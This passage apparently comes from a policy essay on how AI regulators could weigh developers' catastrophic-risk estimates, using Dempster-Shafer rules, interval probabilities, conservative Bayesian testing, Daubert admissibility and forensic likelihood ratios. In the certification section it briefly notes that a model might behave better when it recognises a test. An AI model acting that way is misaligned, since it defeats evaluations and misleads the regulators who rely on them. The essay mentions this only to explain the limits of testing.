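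Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest is all ignorance, there is no conflict, and their combined Belief is

$$0.15\times0.2+0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.2=0.32.$$

If one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe, another assigns 0.2, and both assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe to a degree of 0.03 and on safety to a degree of 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the other numbers up until they total 1, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats both experts as only 30% reliable.

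| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

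The Belief in a catastrophe varies tenfold with the method, even though the experts' opinions stay the same. A developer who could choose the method would therefore have a lot of influence over the result.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) recounts a counterexample by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, and the rule multiplies their probabilities for it to get 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. It discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict, divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

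Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor has given one disease a probability of exactly zero, so if both are infallible, the tumour is the only possibility left. Ordinary probability theory would give the same answer. *Zadeh Example*, a worked tutorial that builds on a defence by R. Haenni, assumes instead that at least one doctor is right, and finds a 98% Belief that the disease is either meningitis or concussion. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified version of the problem and left the original open. That is true, but real experts are fallible, so the modified version may be more useful. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule puts the tumour at about 1% and the other two diseases at about 47% each.

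Regulators should probably worry more about a less obvious failure, in which Dempster's rule ignores one source entirely. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) describes two equally reliable doctors, the second of whom has no influence on the result even when their opinions conflict only slightly. The same can happen with triplets if, for example, a developer is certain that its model is safe, [0, 1, 0], and an outside evaluator offers [0.2, 0.3, 0.5]. The conflict is only 0.2, but Dempster's rule discards it and returns the developer's [0, 1, 0]. Yager's rule would give [0, 0.8, 0.2], which keeps the evaluator's doubt as ignorance.

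Lohn acknowledges that the variety of methods and their occasional paradoxes are an important shortcoming. He quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's praise for the language of Belief and Plausibility, but Pearl was much less happy with the calculations. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl was pleased that most of his discussants agreed that using belief functions and Dempster's rule blindly "can be very dangerous indeed". A regulator could use the language without the calculations by printing the experts' triplets side by side instead of combining them.

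### Interval probabilities and Elga's bets

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give a range. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce think the answer should be an interval, perhaps 10% to 80%, because the evidence is so thin. Joyce stresses that even a perfect reasoner would have no grounds for giving an exact figure such as 54%.

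Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would nevertheless have one exact probability. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other to someone who knows both are coming. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. An interval of 10% to 80% contains both figures, so under many rules for choosing with intervals, including Walley's, the person may refuse both bets. But accepting both would have earned $5 whatever the weather. No one with a single probability would refuse both, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

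Regulators could make the same mistake. Suppose, as before, that releasing a model brings benefits of $50 million and an attack does $10 billion of harm, so release makes sense if the probability of an attack is below 0.5%. Suppose also that the government can buy insurance for $20 million that pays out $10.1 billion after an attack, so buying it makes sense if the probability is above about 0.2%. An official whose interval for that probability is 0.01% to 2% could refuse the release because the risk might be high and refuse the insurance because the risk might be low. In money terms, accepting both would have left the public $30 million better off without an attack and $130 million better off with one.

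One possible fix is to act on the middle of the interval. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it can hardly justify an exact price for a bet. For very small risks, the middle itself is unclear. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 2% is about 1%, but the geometric mean, which treats "ten times more" and "ten times less" as equal steps, is 0.14%. With a limit of 0.5%, using the ordinary average would lead to refusal, while using the geometric mean would lead to approval.

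Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much about sequences of decisions, and that someone with an interval can handle them reasonably. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that at least one model of choice with intervals satisfies a slightly weaker principle than Elga's. A commenter in a July 2026 online discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* pointed out that anyone who knows both bets are coming can treat them as one decision with four options and rule out "neither".

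Elga replies that once the first bet is gone, someone who cares only about money faces the same choice as a person who was offered only the second, so it is hard to see why one must accept it while the other may refuse. This is a good objection for perfectly rational gamblers, but it matters less for a regulator, who can publish a policy covering related decisions and has reasons to stick to it that a gambler lacks, such as fairness to applicants.

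### When the interval spans the limit

An interval has the same drawback as a broad band. If the limit is 0.5%, an interval of 0.01% to 2% doesn't show whether the risk is within it. Under some of the rules Elga surveys, the official could decide either way. Under others, the official must compare the worst cases. Approval at a 2% risk has an expected loss of $150 million and refusal has none, so under these rules the official would refuse.

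Bradley, who supports imprecise probabilities, tried applying such rules to climate decisions and reached largely negative conclusions. Bradley thinks decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. Assigning the burden of proof can make them somewhat easier. If the developer bears it, the decision should be based on the upper end of the interval, and the developer of this model needs better evidence to lower that end from 2% to below 0.5%. If the state bears it, the lower end is used instead, and 0.01% is not enough to stop the release.

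Using the upper end gives developers a reason to run tests that might narrow the interval, but it also tempts them to claim a narrow interval without running any. A regulator could guard against this by also getting intervals from outside assessors. But it should not use Plausibility as the upper end. Nearly any unstudied system, even a harmless one, has a Plausibility close to 100%, so that rule would ban almost everything new.

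The regulator also has choices besides yes and no. For example, it could let a few hundred vetted customers use the model for six months while the developer investigates whatever widens the interval most. If the developer had reported only "0.1%", the regulator could not have told from that figure that this was worth doing.

### Conservative bounds from tests

Sometimes a regulator needs only the upper end of a probability range, and testing can provide it for certain kinds of failure. Engineers who assess safety-critical software developed a technique for this called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail for a system that has never failed. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking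 of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is smaller than 0.001. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the analyst then considers every prior that fits this belief, updates each one on the test results and reports the worst answer.

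Before any tests, the worst prior that fits the example puts the remaining 10% on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next run is then about

$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times1\approx10\%.$$

A system that completes 1,000 runs without a failure doesn't fail every time, so the worst case drops to about 0.104%. More successful runs will never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated belief still allows a failure rate just under 0.1%. An assessor who instead starts with 50% confidence that the system cannot fail in this way gets a worst case of 0.028% after the same 1,000 runs, and further successes keep lowering it. The method therefore makes it fairly easy to see how much of a low figure comes from the tests and how much from the assessor's starting belief.

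The method is easy to misuse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, found that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate gives an optimistic probability that the rate is below a required bound. Assessors should be just as cautious when they doubt the data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who knows that two failures happened but not what kinds they were. The assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and use the lowest.

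According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), successful tests can even count against a system if the assessor allows that test runs may depend on one another. If the runs all resemble each other, a system slightly worse than required could pass all of them about as easily as it passes the first. A very long series of successes then fits that explanation better than it fits independent tests of a good system, because even a good system would have failed occasionally. Tests of AI models are often variations on a few prompts, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

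### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems in two stages, modeled on aviation. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then samples from those conditions, and a statistical tool computes an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system passes if the bound is at or below the authority's limit. The tool needs no access to the system's inner workings, so a third party can repeat the test.

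Levy and Perl's example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The authority allows one failure per billion hours and divides this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often cars encounter it. The tool distorts images of pedestrians in these ways and estimates how often the system would miss one. They present this as a proof of concept and have not certified a real car. Their method also could not practically verify the limit they chose, because the inequality they use to bound the error would need around two quintillion images for a margin of one in a billion.

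The public can learn from such a certificate exactly how much risk the authority has accepted, which they can't learn from Europe's Code of Practice or California's SB 53. But the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, inputs unlike those in the tests or "black swan" events. The statistics also assume that the system's scores follow a bell curve after a mathematical adjustment, which is often untrue for language models when the distortions are random typing errors. Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

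For a frontier model, test data can cover failures that are frequent, recognizable and spread over conditions a tester can sample. It would be useful to bound how often an agent deletes a file it was told to keep, or how often the safeguards miss a dangerous request from an ordinary user. Those bounds would not apply to terrorists, who keep rewording a request until one version works, or to a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. The developer's 0.1% concerns a deliberate attack, so no certificate of this type could replace that figure.

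### The climate panel's two scales

Where tests can't provide a bound, a developer can at least say how good the evidence behind its number is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) reports that risk analysis specialists recommend publishing a probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it, as strong, moderate or weak. There is some consensus in that field that this informs people better than other ways of expressing uncertainty.

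The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long used a similar arrangement. Its 2010 guidance note gives authors one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose one based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. They normally use a likelihood term only if their confidence is high. Otherwise they mostly report the finding with its level of confidence and no probability.

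The panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change used this approach for a poorly understood disaster. With very high emissions, it projected a likely sea level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It also warned coastal planners, without making up a probability, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because the ice sheets are not understood well enough, and it marked this warning "low confidence".

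AI regulators could copy the confidence scale more easily than the likelihood scale. The likelihood scale, like the American intelligence one, is too coarse for very small risks, so a safety case would need a numerical range instead. For example, it could state "0.01% to 2% a year, low confidence" and then explain the low rating.

People read the likelihood terms as too close to 50%, and they also don't fully separate the likelihood scale from the confidence scale. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists who had written for the panel. These scientists gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the official definitions. A regulator's staff may well do the same, and count the same doubt twice. A developer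 who reports both a probability range and a confidence rating should therefore say whether the range already allows for the weakness of the evidence.

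## The case for admitting only estimates from a tested method

With confidence ratings, a safety case can include any estimate, and readers have to discount the weak ones. A stricter regulator could ask how the developer arrived at its 0.1%, and ignore the figure if the method had never been shown to work. American federal courts have treated expert testimony roughly this way since 1993.

### Daubert and its five factors

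For most of the twentieth century, American judges asked mainly whether other scientists accepted an expert's method. This standard came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a court refused to consider the results of an early lie detector. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual for federal judges, says that a judge applying the standard could essentially count how many scientists accepted the method.

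Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) changed the standard. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and no study had found that the drug causes birth defects. The families had eight experts with equally impressive credentials, who relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept these methods.

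The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the test. Under the federal rules of evidence, a scientific expert has to offer knowledge, which Blackmun took to mean "more than subjective belief or unsupported speculation". A judge must therefore check the expert's method before the jury hears the result. He suggested five things to consider:

1. whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
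2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether there are standards for using it, and whether people keep to them;
5. whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Blackmun meant this list to be flexible and set no pass mark. He told judges to assess the method rather than the conclusion, and to check that the method fits the question. For example, an astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether the full moon made somebody behave irrationally.

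The families won this argument but still lost their case. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges found that the experts had done their research for the lawsuit, that nobody had reviewed it, and that the experts had not explained their method. The court had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". A regulator is in much the same position when it receives an estimate of 0.1% with no explanation of how it was reached.

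### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a man blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. One study his experts cited had found a different cancer in infant mice. They also cited four studies of people. Two had found no significant link, one didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court saw an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion, which were connected only by the experts' word, or *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). Justice Stevens objected that the majority had assessed the studies one at a time, when an expert could reasonably draw a conclusion from all of them together.

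*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who don't claim to be scientists. A tire expert had devised his own test for whether misuse or a defect caused a blowout. He found some of the test's signs of misuse on the tire but still blamed a defect. The Court accepted that an expert may rely on experience, as a perfume tester does who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. But it expected experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. Nobody had argued that the tire expert would have reported the same conclusion to his former employer, Michelin, on the same grounds.

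Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, has included the substance of these decisions since 2000. It changed again in December 2023 because many judges had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to weigh it. The rule now says explicitly that whoever offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements, including enough data and a reliable method reliably applied. The amendment also targets experts who overstate their results. The National Academies give the example of a witness who used phone records to place a phone at a precise location when the technique could only identify a general area.

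"More likely than not" would be a low standard for a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator is 51% confident that the method behind the 0.1% is reliable, and thinks the true risk is 10% if it isn't. The overall probability of an attack is then

$$0.51\times0.001+0.49\times0.1\approx5\%.$$

A number that passed the test would still only have earned a hearing, and the regulator could give it very little weight.

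### The 0.1% as one expert's opinion

Suppose the developer pays a respected biosecurity expert to read its test results. She writes that in her professional judgement the chance of an attack is 0.1%, and gives no further explanation.

Nobody can test her method, because she hasn't described one. Another expert with the same documents might say 2%, and nobody could find out where their reasoning diverged. Reviewers would have only the number and her CV to examine. Her error rate is unknown, and no standard governs how she gets from test results to a probability. Some people in her field may trust her, but that is not the same as accepting a method. Her opinion fails all five factors, and it fits the description in *Joiner* because only her word connects the test results to the 0.1%.

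*Kumho Tire* allows experts to rely on experience, and gives a perfume tester as an example. The tester has smelled thousands of perfumes and has presumably found out when he was wrong. The safety expert has never seen a model help to kill 1,000 people, and has had no chance to learn from misjudging how likely that was.

She could improve her position by publishing her reasoning for others to criticize. If she had also made several hundred forecasts on related questions whose answers are now known, the regulator could calculate how accurate they were. Her estimate would then come from something closer to a tested method.

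### The 0.1% from a documented elicitation

Suppose the developer pays an outside organization to run an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The organization publishes its protocol in advance and recruits twelve experts. It splits the attack into stages and records each expert's estimates, ranges and reasons. It also asks them 20 related questions whose answers it knows, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on these. The combined estimate is again 0.1%.

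| Factor | One expert's opinion | Documented elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Fails | Meets it for questions with known answers, but not for the attack |
| Peer review | Fails, but could meet it by publishing her reasoning | Could meet it if the developer allows full publication |
| Error rate | Fails, unless she has a long record of forecasts | Meets it for the test questions and fails for the final figure |
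| Standards | Fails | Meets it if the organization followed its protocol |
| General acceptance | Fails | Could meet it, since other fields use elicitation, but AI researchers haven't agreed on a procedure |

The elicitation does much better, but mostly on the steps before the final number. Suppose the experts' answers to the 20 questions were typically within a factor of three of the truth. If they judged the attack equally well, an estimate of 0.1% would mean that the risk was probably between about 0.03% and 0.3%. Under the 2023 amendment, a developer that reported only "0.1%" would be overstating what its method can show.

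The "if" in that calculation is hard to defend. The test questions might ask how many laboratories can synthesize a certain virus, or how often students fail at a certain procedure. Being good at these doesn't automatically make someone good at judging a catastrophe that has never happened, any more than knowing the phases of the moon makes someone an expert on behaviour. Without evidence of how far experts' measured accuracy carries over from one kind of question to another, the developer has an analytical gap of its own, though probably a narrower one than the gap between infant mice and a man with lung cancer.

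Other methods can avoid this problem. When an appeals court approved a DNA-matching program in 2021, it could rely on tests in which laboratories had mixed DNA from several sources and checked the program's results. Nobody can cause a catastrophe as a test, but the organization could test some of the stages leading to one. It could ask the experts to predict how much better novices will do at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, then run the experiment and compare. This would not test the estimate of how many groups would attempt an attack, or the way the organization combined the stages.

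The appeals court in *Daubert* also asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, and under *Kumho Tire*, courts ask whether an expert is as careful in court as at work. A regulator could usefully ask whether the developer uses the 0.1% for anything except getting approval. If the company had relied on the same figure when it bought insurance or decided how much to spend on safeguards, that would be some evidence that it believed the figure. If its internal planning documents used 1% instead, the regulator would learn more from that discrepancy than from the elicitation.

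A judge who followed Blackmun's advice to be flexible might well admit the elicitation, at least for the individual stages, but a judge who considered a known error rate essential would exclude the overall estimate. Because the factors set no threshold for admission, two regulators could apply them in good faith to the same file and reach different results.

### Regulatory Daubert

Rule 702 governs evidence in court. It doesn't bind agencies when they write rules or issue permits, but some American lawyers have wanted to extend its principles to them. In *Regulatory Daubert*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) proposed that judges apply Daubert's principles when they review the science behind an agency's rules. They argued that if the law protects private litigants from junk science, the public deserves at least as much protection from rules that can cost billions of dollars.

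Their main target was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In one case they cite, the EPA had classified a chemical as a high-risk air pollutant using a model of how gases disperse, although the chemical was a solid at the relevant temperatures. A court struck the decision down. Raul and Dwyer thought too many other judges simply deferred to the agency once it called something science. They wanted courts to ask six questions:

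1. Were the agency's methods reliable and scientifically valid?
2. Was the evidence relevant to the issue?
3. Did the agency disclose its assumptions and uncertainties?
4. Does the evidence support the conclusion?
5. Did the agency consider all the important factors?
6. Is there a rational connection between the facts and the decision?

Under the proposal, courts would still defer to an agency that passed Daubert review. Before the proposal, two courts had declined to apply Daubert to agencies, and one called such review "intrusive, undeferential, and not required".

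In a frontier AI safety case, the developer supplies the science and the agency assesses it, so the agency could ask the developer the six questions. The one about assumptions and uncertainties may be the most useful, because a developer can answer it today without a tested method. But if the agency refused a model, the developer could also go to court and have a judge ask the agency the same questions. The agency would then have to defend its own estimate of the risk, which might be no better tested than the developer's.

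The proposal's critics worry about this sort of lawsuit. Wagner (2004), in *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act*, recalls that before the 1970s, people in the United States who were harmed by toxic products had to prove in court what had caused their injuries. The science was usually too uncertain for that, so most of the companies responsible escaped liability. Congress responded with laws that let agencies act against potential hazards without definitive evidence of harm. Most of these laws also tell the EPA to err on the side of protection, so it can set a lower standard for evidence that a rule is too weak than for evidence that a rule is too strict.

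Wagner adds that judges screen experts partly to avoid confusing juries, and that courts have little scientific help, while agencies employ hundreds of experts. These differences are a good argument for agencies to weigh a doubtful number instead of excluding it. Exclusion also works poorly when the same official rules on admissibility and weighs the evidence, because the official will already have seen the 0.1% even if it is excluded. A regulator could avoid this by giving the method to separate reviewers with the number blacked out. Daubert's focus on methods makes that possible, although the reviewers would miss mistakes in the method that an absurd result would reveal.

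In an earlier article, *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003), Wagner argues that much of a risk estimate isn't science in Daubert's sense. An experiment can show what dose of a pollutant gives tumours to half of a group of mice, but not how to get from high doses to low ones or from mice to people. The agency has to fill these gaps with assumptions that are partly matters of policy. If a court demanded a testable method for every step, it would have to reject every risk estimate. An estimate of the risk from a frontier model has similar gaps, for instance between what the model does in a test and what a terrorist could do with it.

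Wagner thinks the real difficulty is what she calls the "rebuttal problem". Agencies often start from a protective assumption, and there is rarely a legal standard for how much scientific evidence is needed to overturn it. An AI regulator that presumed models unsafe until their developers showed otherwise would face this problem with its first application. Excluding bad estimates wouldn't solve it, because someone would still have to decide how much good evidence is enough.

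McGarity (2005), another law professor, calls *Daubert* review of agencies' risk assessments "a profoundly bad idea". Agencies normally weigh the evidence as a whole, but he expects *Daubert* would make them defend it piece by piece and would reward companies for finding and exaggerating flaws in individual studies. Justice Stevens had made a similar complaint about *Joiner*. A regulator refusing a frontier model would probably rely on several imperfect pieces of evidence, such as a few worrying test results, a minor incident and an elicited probability. The company's lawyers could attack each one separately, even if together they made a strong case.

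Some supporters of Daubert also have doubts. In *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, Bernstein (2015) credits Daubert with improving expert evidence in lawsuits over toxic products, but sees little reason to think judges are more competent in science than agencies.

Raul and Dwyer would answer that their proposal is milder than their critics fear. They cite with approval a court decision that upheld the EPA's safety margin for phosphorus in water, although the agency had no rigorous method for choosing it. The judges reasoned that demanding such a method would stop the EPA from acting against clear dangers it could not quantify. If regulatory Daubert allows safety margins like this one, McGarity's prediction looks too pessimistic. Regulatory Daubert would then also exclude fewer weak numbers than its name suggests, and an AI regulator could use it mainly to make developers explain their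 reasoning.

### The 2025 executive order

Some of these ideas have since become federal policy. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that lists nine criteria for the science that agencies conduct and use. Several, including falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review and openness about error and uncertainty, resemble Daubert's factors. The order also requires reproducible results and no conflicts of interest. Agencies must generally publish the data and models behind influential findings and state the assumptions in those models.

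The order directs agencies to weigh the scientific evidence as a whole, so it doesn't adopt the piecemeal approach that McGarity feared. But under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Its introduction criticizes federal fisheries officials for using a worst-case projection for right whales that they thought was very likely wrong.

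An executive order lasts until a president revokes it or a court blocks it. Trump was still in office in December 2026, so the order presumably still applies. It binds federal agencies, not AI developers, and gives outsiders no right to sue. A developer's 0.1% estimate would matter under the order only if an agency relied on it, for example in deciding whether to buy or restrict a model.

In that case, one official could cite the order's wording as a reason to ignore the attack altogether, because a 0.1% chance is "highly unlikely" in ordinary English and the order attaches no number to the phrase. Another could reply that a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths is plainly pertinent. The developer's estimate meets few of the nine criteria anyway, and it falls furthest short on conflicts of interest.

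### Warnings that would fail the test

Blackmun admitted that screening would sometimes keep juries from hearing about "authentic insights and innovations". He accepted this because a court has to settle a dispute about past events quickly and finally, while scientists can keep revising their conclusions. A regulator also has to decide, but it has less need for finality because it can reopen a decision later. It also has more to lose from missing a true warning, because the events it is concerned with could still be prevented.

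If the method must have a known error rate, the rule excludes every estimate of an unprecedented event, which amounts to refusing subjective estimates altogether. It excludes a developer's reassuring estimate of 0.1% as well as the 5% estimate of an employee who resigns in alarm.

The engineers who tried to stop the *Challenger* launch would have had trouble getting their warning past such a filter. They knew that the coldest previous launch had left the worst signs of hot gas leaking past the seals. But a launch in warm weather had shown some leakage too, and they could not calculate how likely the seals were to fail at a temperature no shuttle had launched in. An opponent could have correctly objected that there was an analytical gap between their data and their conclusion, even though the engineers were right about the launch.

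Courts sometimes relax the test when data are scarce. The National Academies quote an appeals court that was willing to hear unpublished expert opinions about rare diseases, since few researchers study those diseases. This gives only a little support to admitting untested estimates of AI risks that have no base rates, because experts on a rare disease can at least draw on actual cases.

Supporters of the filter have a better reply, which is that excluding a probability doesn't exclude the evidence behind it. The *Challenger* engineers' best evidence was the state of the seals, not a percentage. A biosecurity expert whose 5% estimate is inadmissible can still show the regulator a test in which the model talked a novice through the hardest step of making a weapon. This reply is convincing when a warning rests on something specific, but less so when the expert mainly contributes a judgement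 of the combined risk from many small worries, which is often why people consult an expert.

A regulator could also decide how to use an estimate based on the method that produced it. An estimate of 5% from an untested method might be enough to require another month of tests, while only an estimate from a tested method could count towards approval. This would preserve most warnings, but false alarms would cause some delays.

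### Who has to prove what

Rule 702 requires whichever side offers an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable. Although this requirement is the same for both sides, its effect on a frontier model depends on what happens when neither side can meet it.

| Excluded estimate | Developer must prove safety | State must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's 0.1% | The regulator refuses approval, unless the developer's other evidence is sufficient | The developer can release the model, unless the state has evidence of its own |
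| A critic's 5% | The developer still has to prove safety | The developer can release the model, unless the state has other evidence |

Admitting only estimates from a tested method, like refusing all subjective estimates, favours whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof. California's SB 53 comes closer to putting that burden on those who want to stop a release, since developers don't need permission to release a model.

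The *Challenger* launch shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, told the official inquiry that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe, whereas in a normal review people had to show that a launch was safe. Although the engineers' evidence couldn't prove that the seals would fail, it raised more than enough doubt to keep anyone from proving that they would hold.

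If the state carries the burden of proof, a developer may even want to exclude its own estimate. Suppose the law allows the state to stop a model whose annual risk exceeds 0.01%. The developer's estimate of 0.1% would then be the best evidence against the model, and the developer's lawyers could argue that the estimate should be ignored because it came from an untested method.

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone develops better methods. Wagner points out that companies have little reason to study the harm their products do, because the results are as likely to bring more regulation as less. Admitting only estimates from tested methods makes this worse when the state has to prove danger, since a developer that pays for a careful elicitation may create the only admissible evidence against its own model. If the developer has to prove safety, it needs admissible evidence to get approval,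 so it has a reason to pay for the test questions and the experiments with novices. A regulator who wants to admit only tested methods should therefore probably first put the burden of proof on the developer.

It could also copy the asymmetry in American environmental law by requiring a tested method only for estimates that support release. A competitor could then delay a model's release by commissioning an alarming estimate. Allowing untested estimates only to trigger further tests would reduce that risk, as would requiring critics to disclose who paid them.

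## Whether one person's likelihood ratio can serve another's decision

The developer's 0.1% and a critic's 5% are both probabilities of the attack itself. Forensic scientists usually avoid giving a court that kind of number. An examiner who compares a shoeprint from a crime scene with a suspect's trainers reports how strongly the comparison supports the claim that the trainers made it, and leaves the court to decide how probable the claim is. An outside reviewer could do the same for a regulator by reporting how strongly a model's test results support the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Forensic experts have argued for years about whether one person can use another's number in this way.

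### Bayes' rule in odds form

The examiner's number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Lund and Iyer (2017), two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrate it with two urns in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. The first urn contains 99 red balls and one green, and the second contains 99 green and one red. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws a red ball. The chance of red is 99% with the first urn and 1% with the second, so the likelihood ratio for the first urn is 99.

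Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what a person believed beforehand. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If the person chooses the urn by coin toss, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 99, so the chance that the ball came from the first urn is 99%. If the person picks the first urn only one time in a thousand, the posterior odds are 99/999, and the chance is only 9%. Strong evidence in a real case can leave a claim just as doubtful. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one gun on a list of 100,000, all equally likely, before the comparison, to have fired the shot. The odds that this gun fired it are only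 about one to ten.

An examiner's expertise covers the likelihood ratio but not the prior odds. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that prior odds depend on everything in the case except the expert's own evidence. A pathologist, for instance, knows no more than anyone else about the suspect's alibi. Experts who report only the likelihood ratio can stay within their own field.

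The ratio is easy to misread, though. When the person rarely picks the first urn, a red ball is very unlikely if the urn is the second one, but after a red ball is drawn there is still a 91% chance that the urn is the second one. Lawyers call mistaking one probability for the other the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that the defendant is unlikely to be innocent because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent.

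### Whose ratio goes into the formula

Some forensic scientists expect a juror to take the expert's ratio and put it straight into Bayes' rule:

$$\text{juror's posterior odds}=\text{juror's prior odds}\times\text{expert's likelihood ratio}.$$

Lund and Iyer find no support in Bayesian theory for using one person's likelihood ratio in another's decision. The theory tells one person how to keep their own beliefs consistent. A juror would combine their prior odds with their own likelihood ratio, and the theory gives them no reason to adopt anyone else's. This matters because the ratio, unlike the weight of a bullet, depends partly on the beliefs of the person calculating it.

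One reason is that a claim can be false in many ways. If the defendant's trainers didn't make the print, someone else's did, and the probability of a match depends on whose:

$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{other shoes})=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{match}\mid\text{person }j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probability that person $j$ left the print, given that the defendant didn't. Suppose an expert imagines a random stranger, whose shoes would match one time in a thousand. If the defendant's own shoes would certainly match, the ratio is 1,000. A juror thinks there is a 10% chance that the culprit, if it wasn't the defendant, was his flatmate, who owns the same trainers. For this juror the probability of a match is about 0.1, and the ratio is only about 10. The expert has done nothing wrong, but 1,000 is far too high for this juror.

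Different statistical assumptions can also change the ratio. In Lund and Iyer's main example, a burglar breaks a window and the police find glass on a suspect. An examiner measures the refractive index, or how strongly the glass bends light, of ten fragments from the window and five from the suspect. The averages are 1.518458 and 1.518472. How much such a close match means depends on how much the index varies within one pane, which Lund and Iyer estimate from 49 fragments of a single pane, and from one pane to another, which they estimate from a survey of 2,269 panes.

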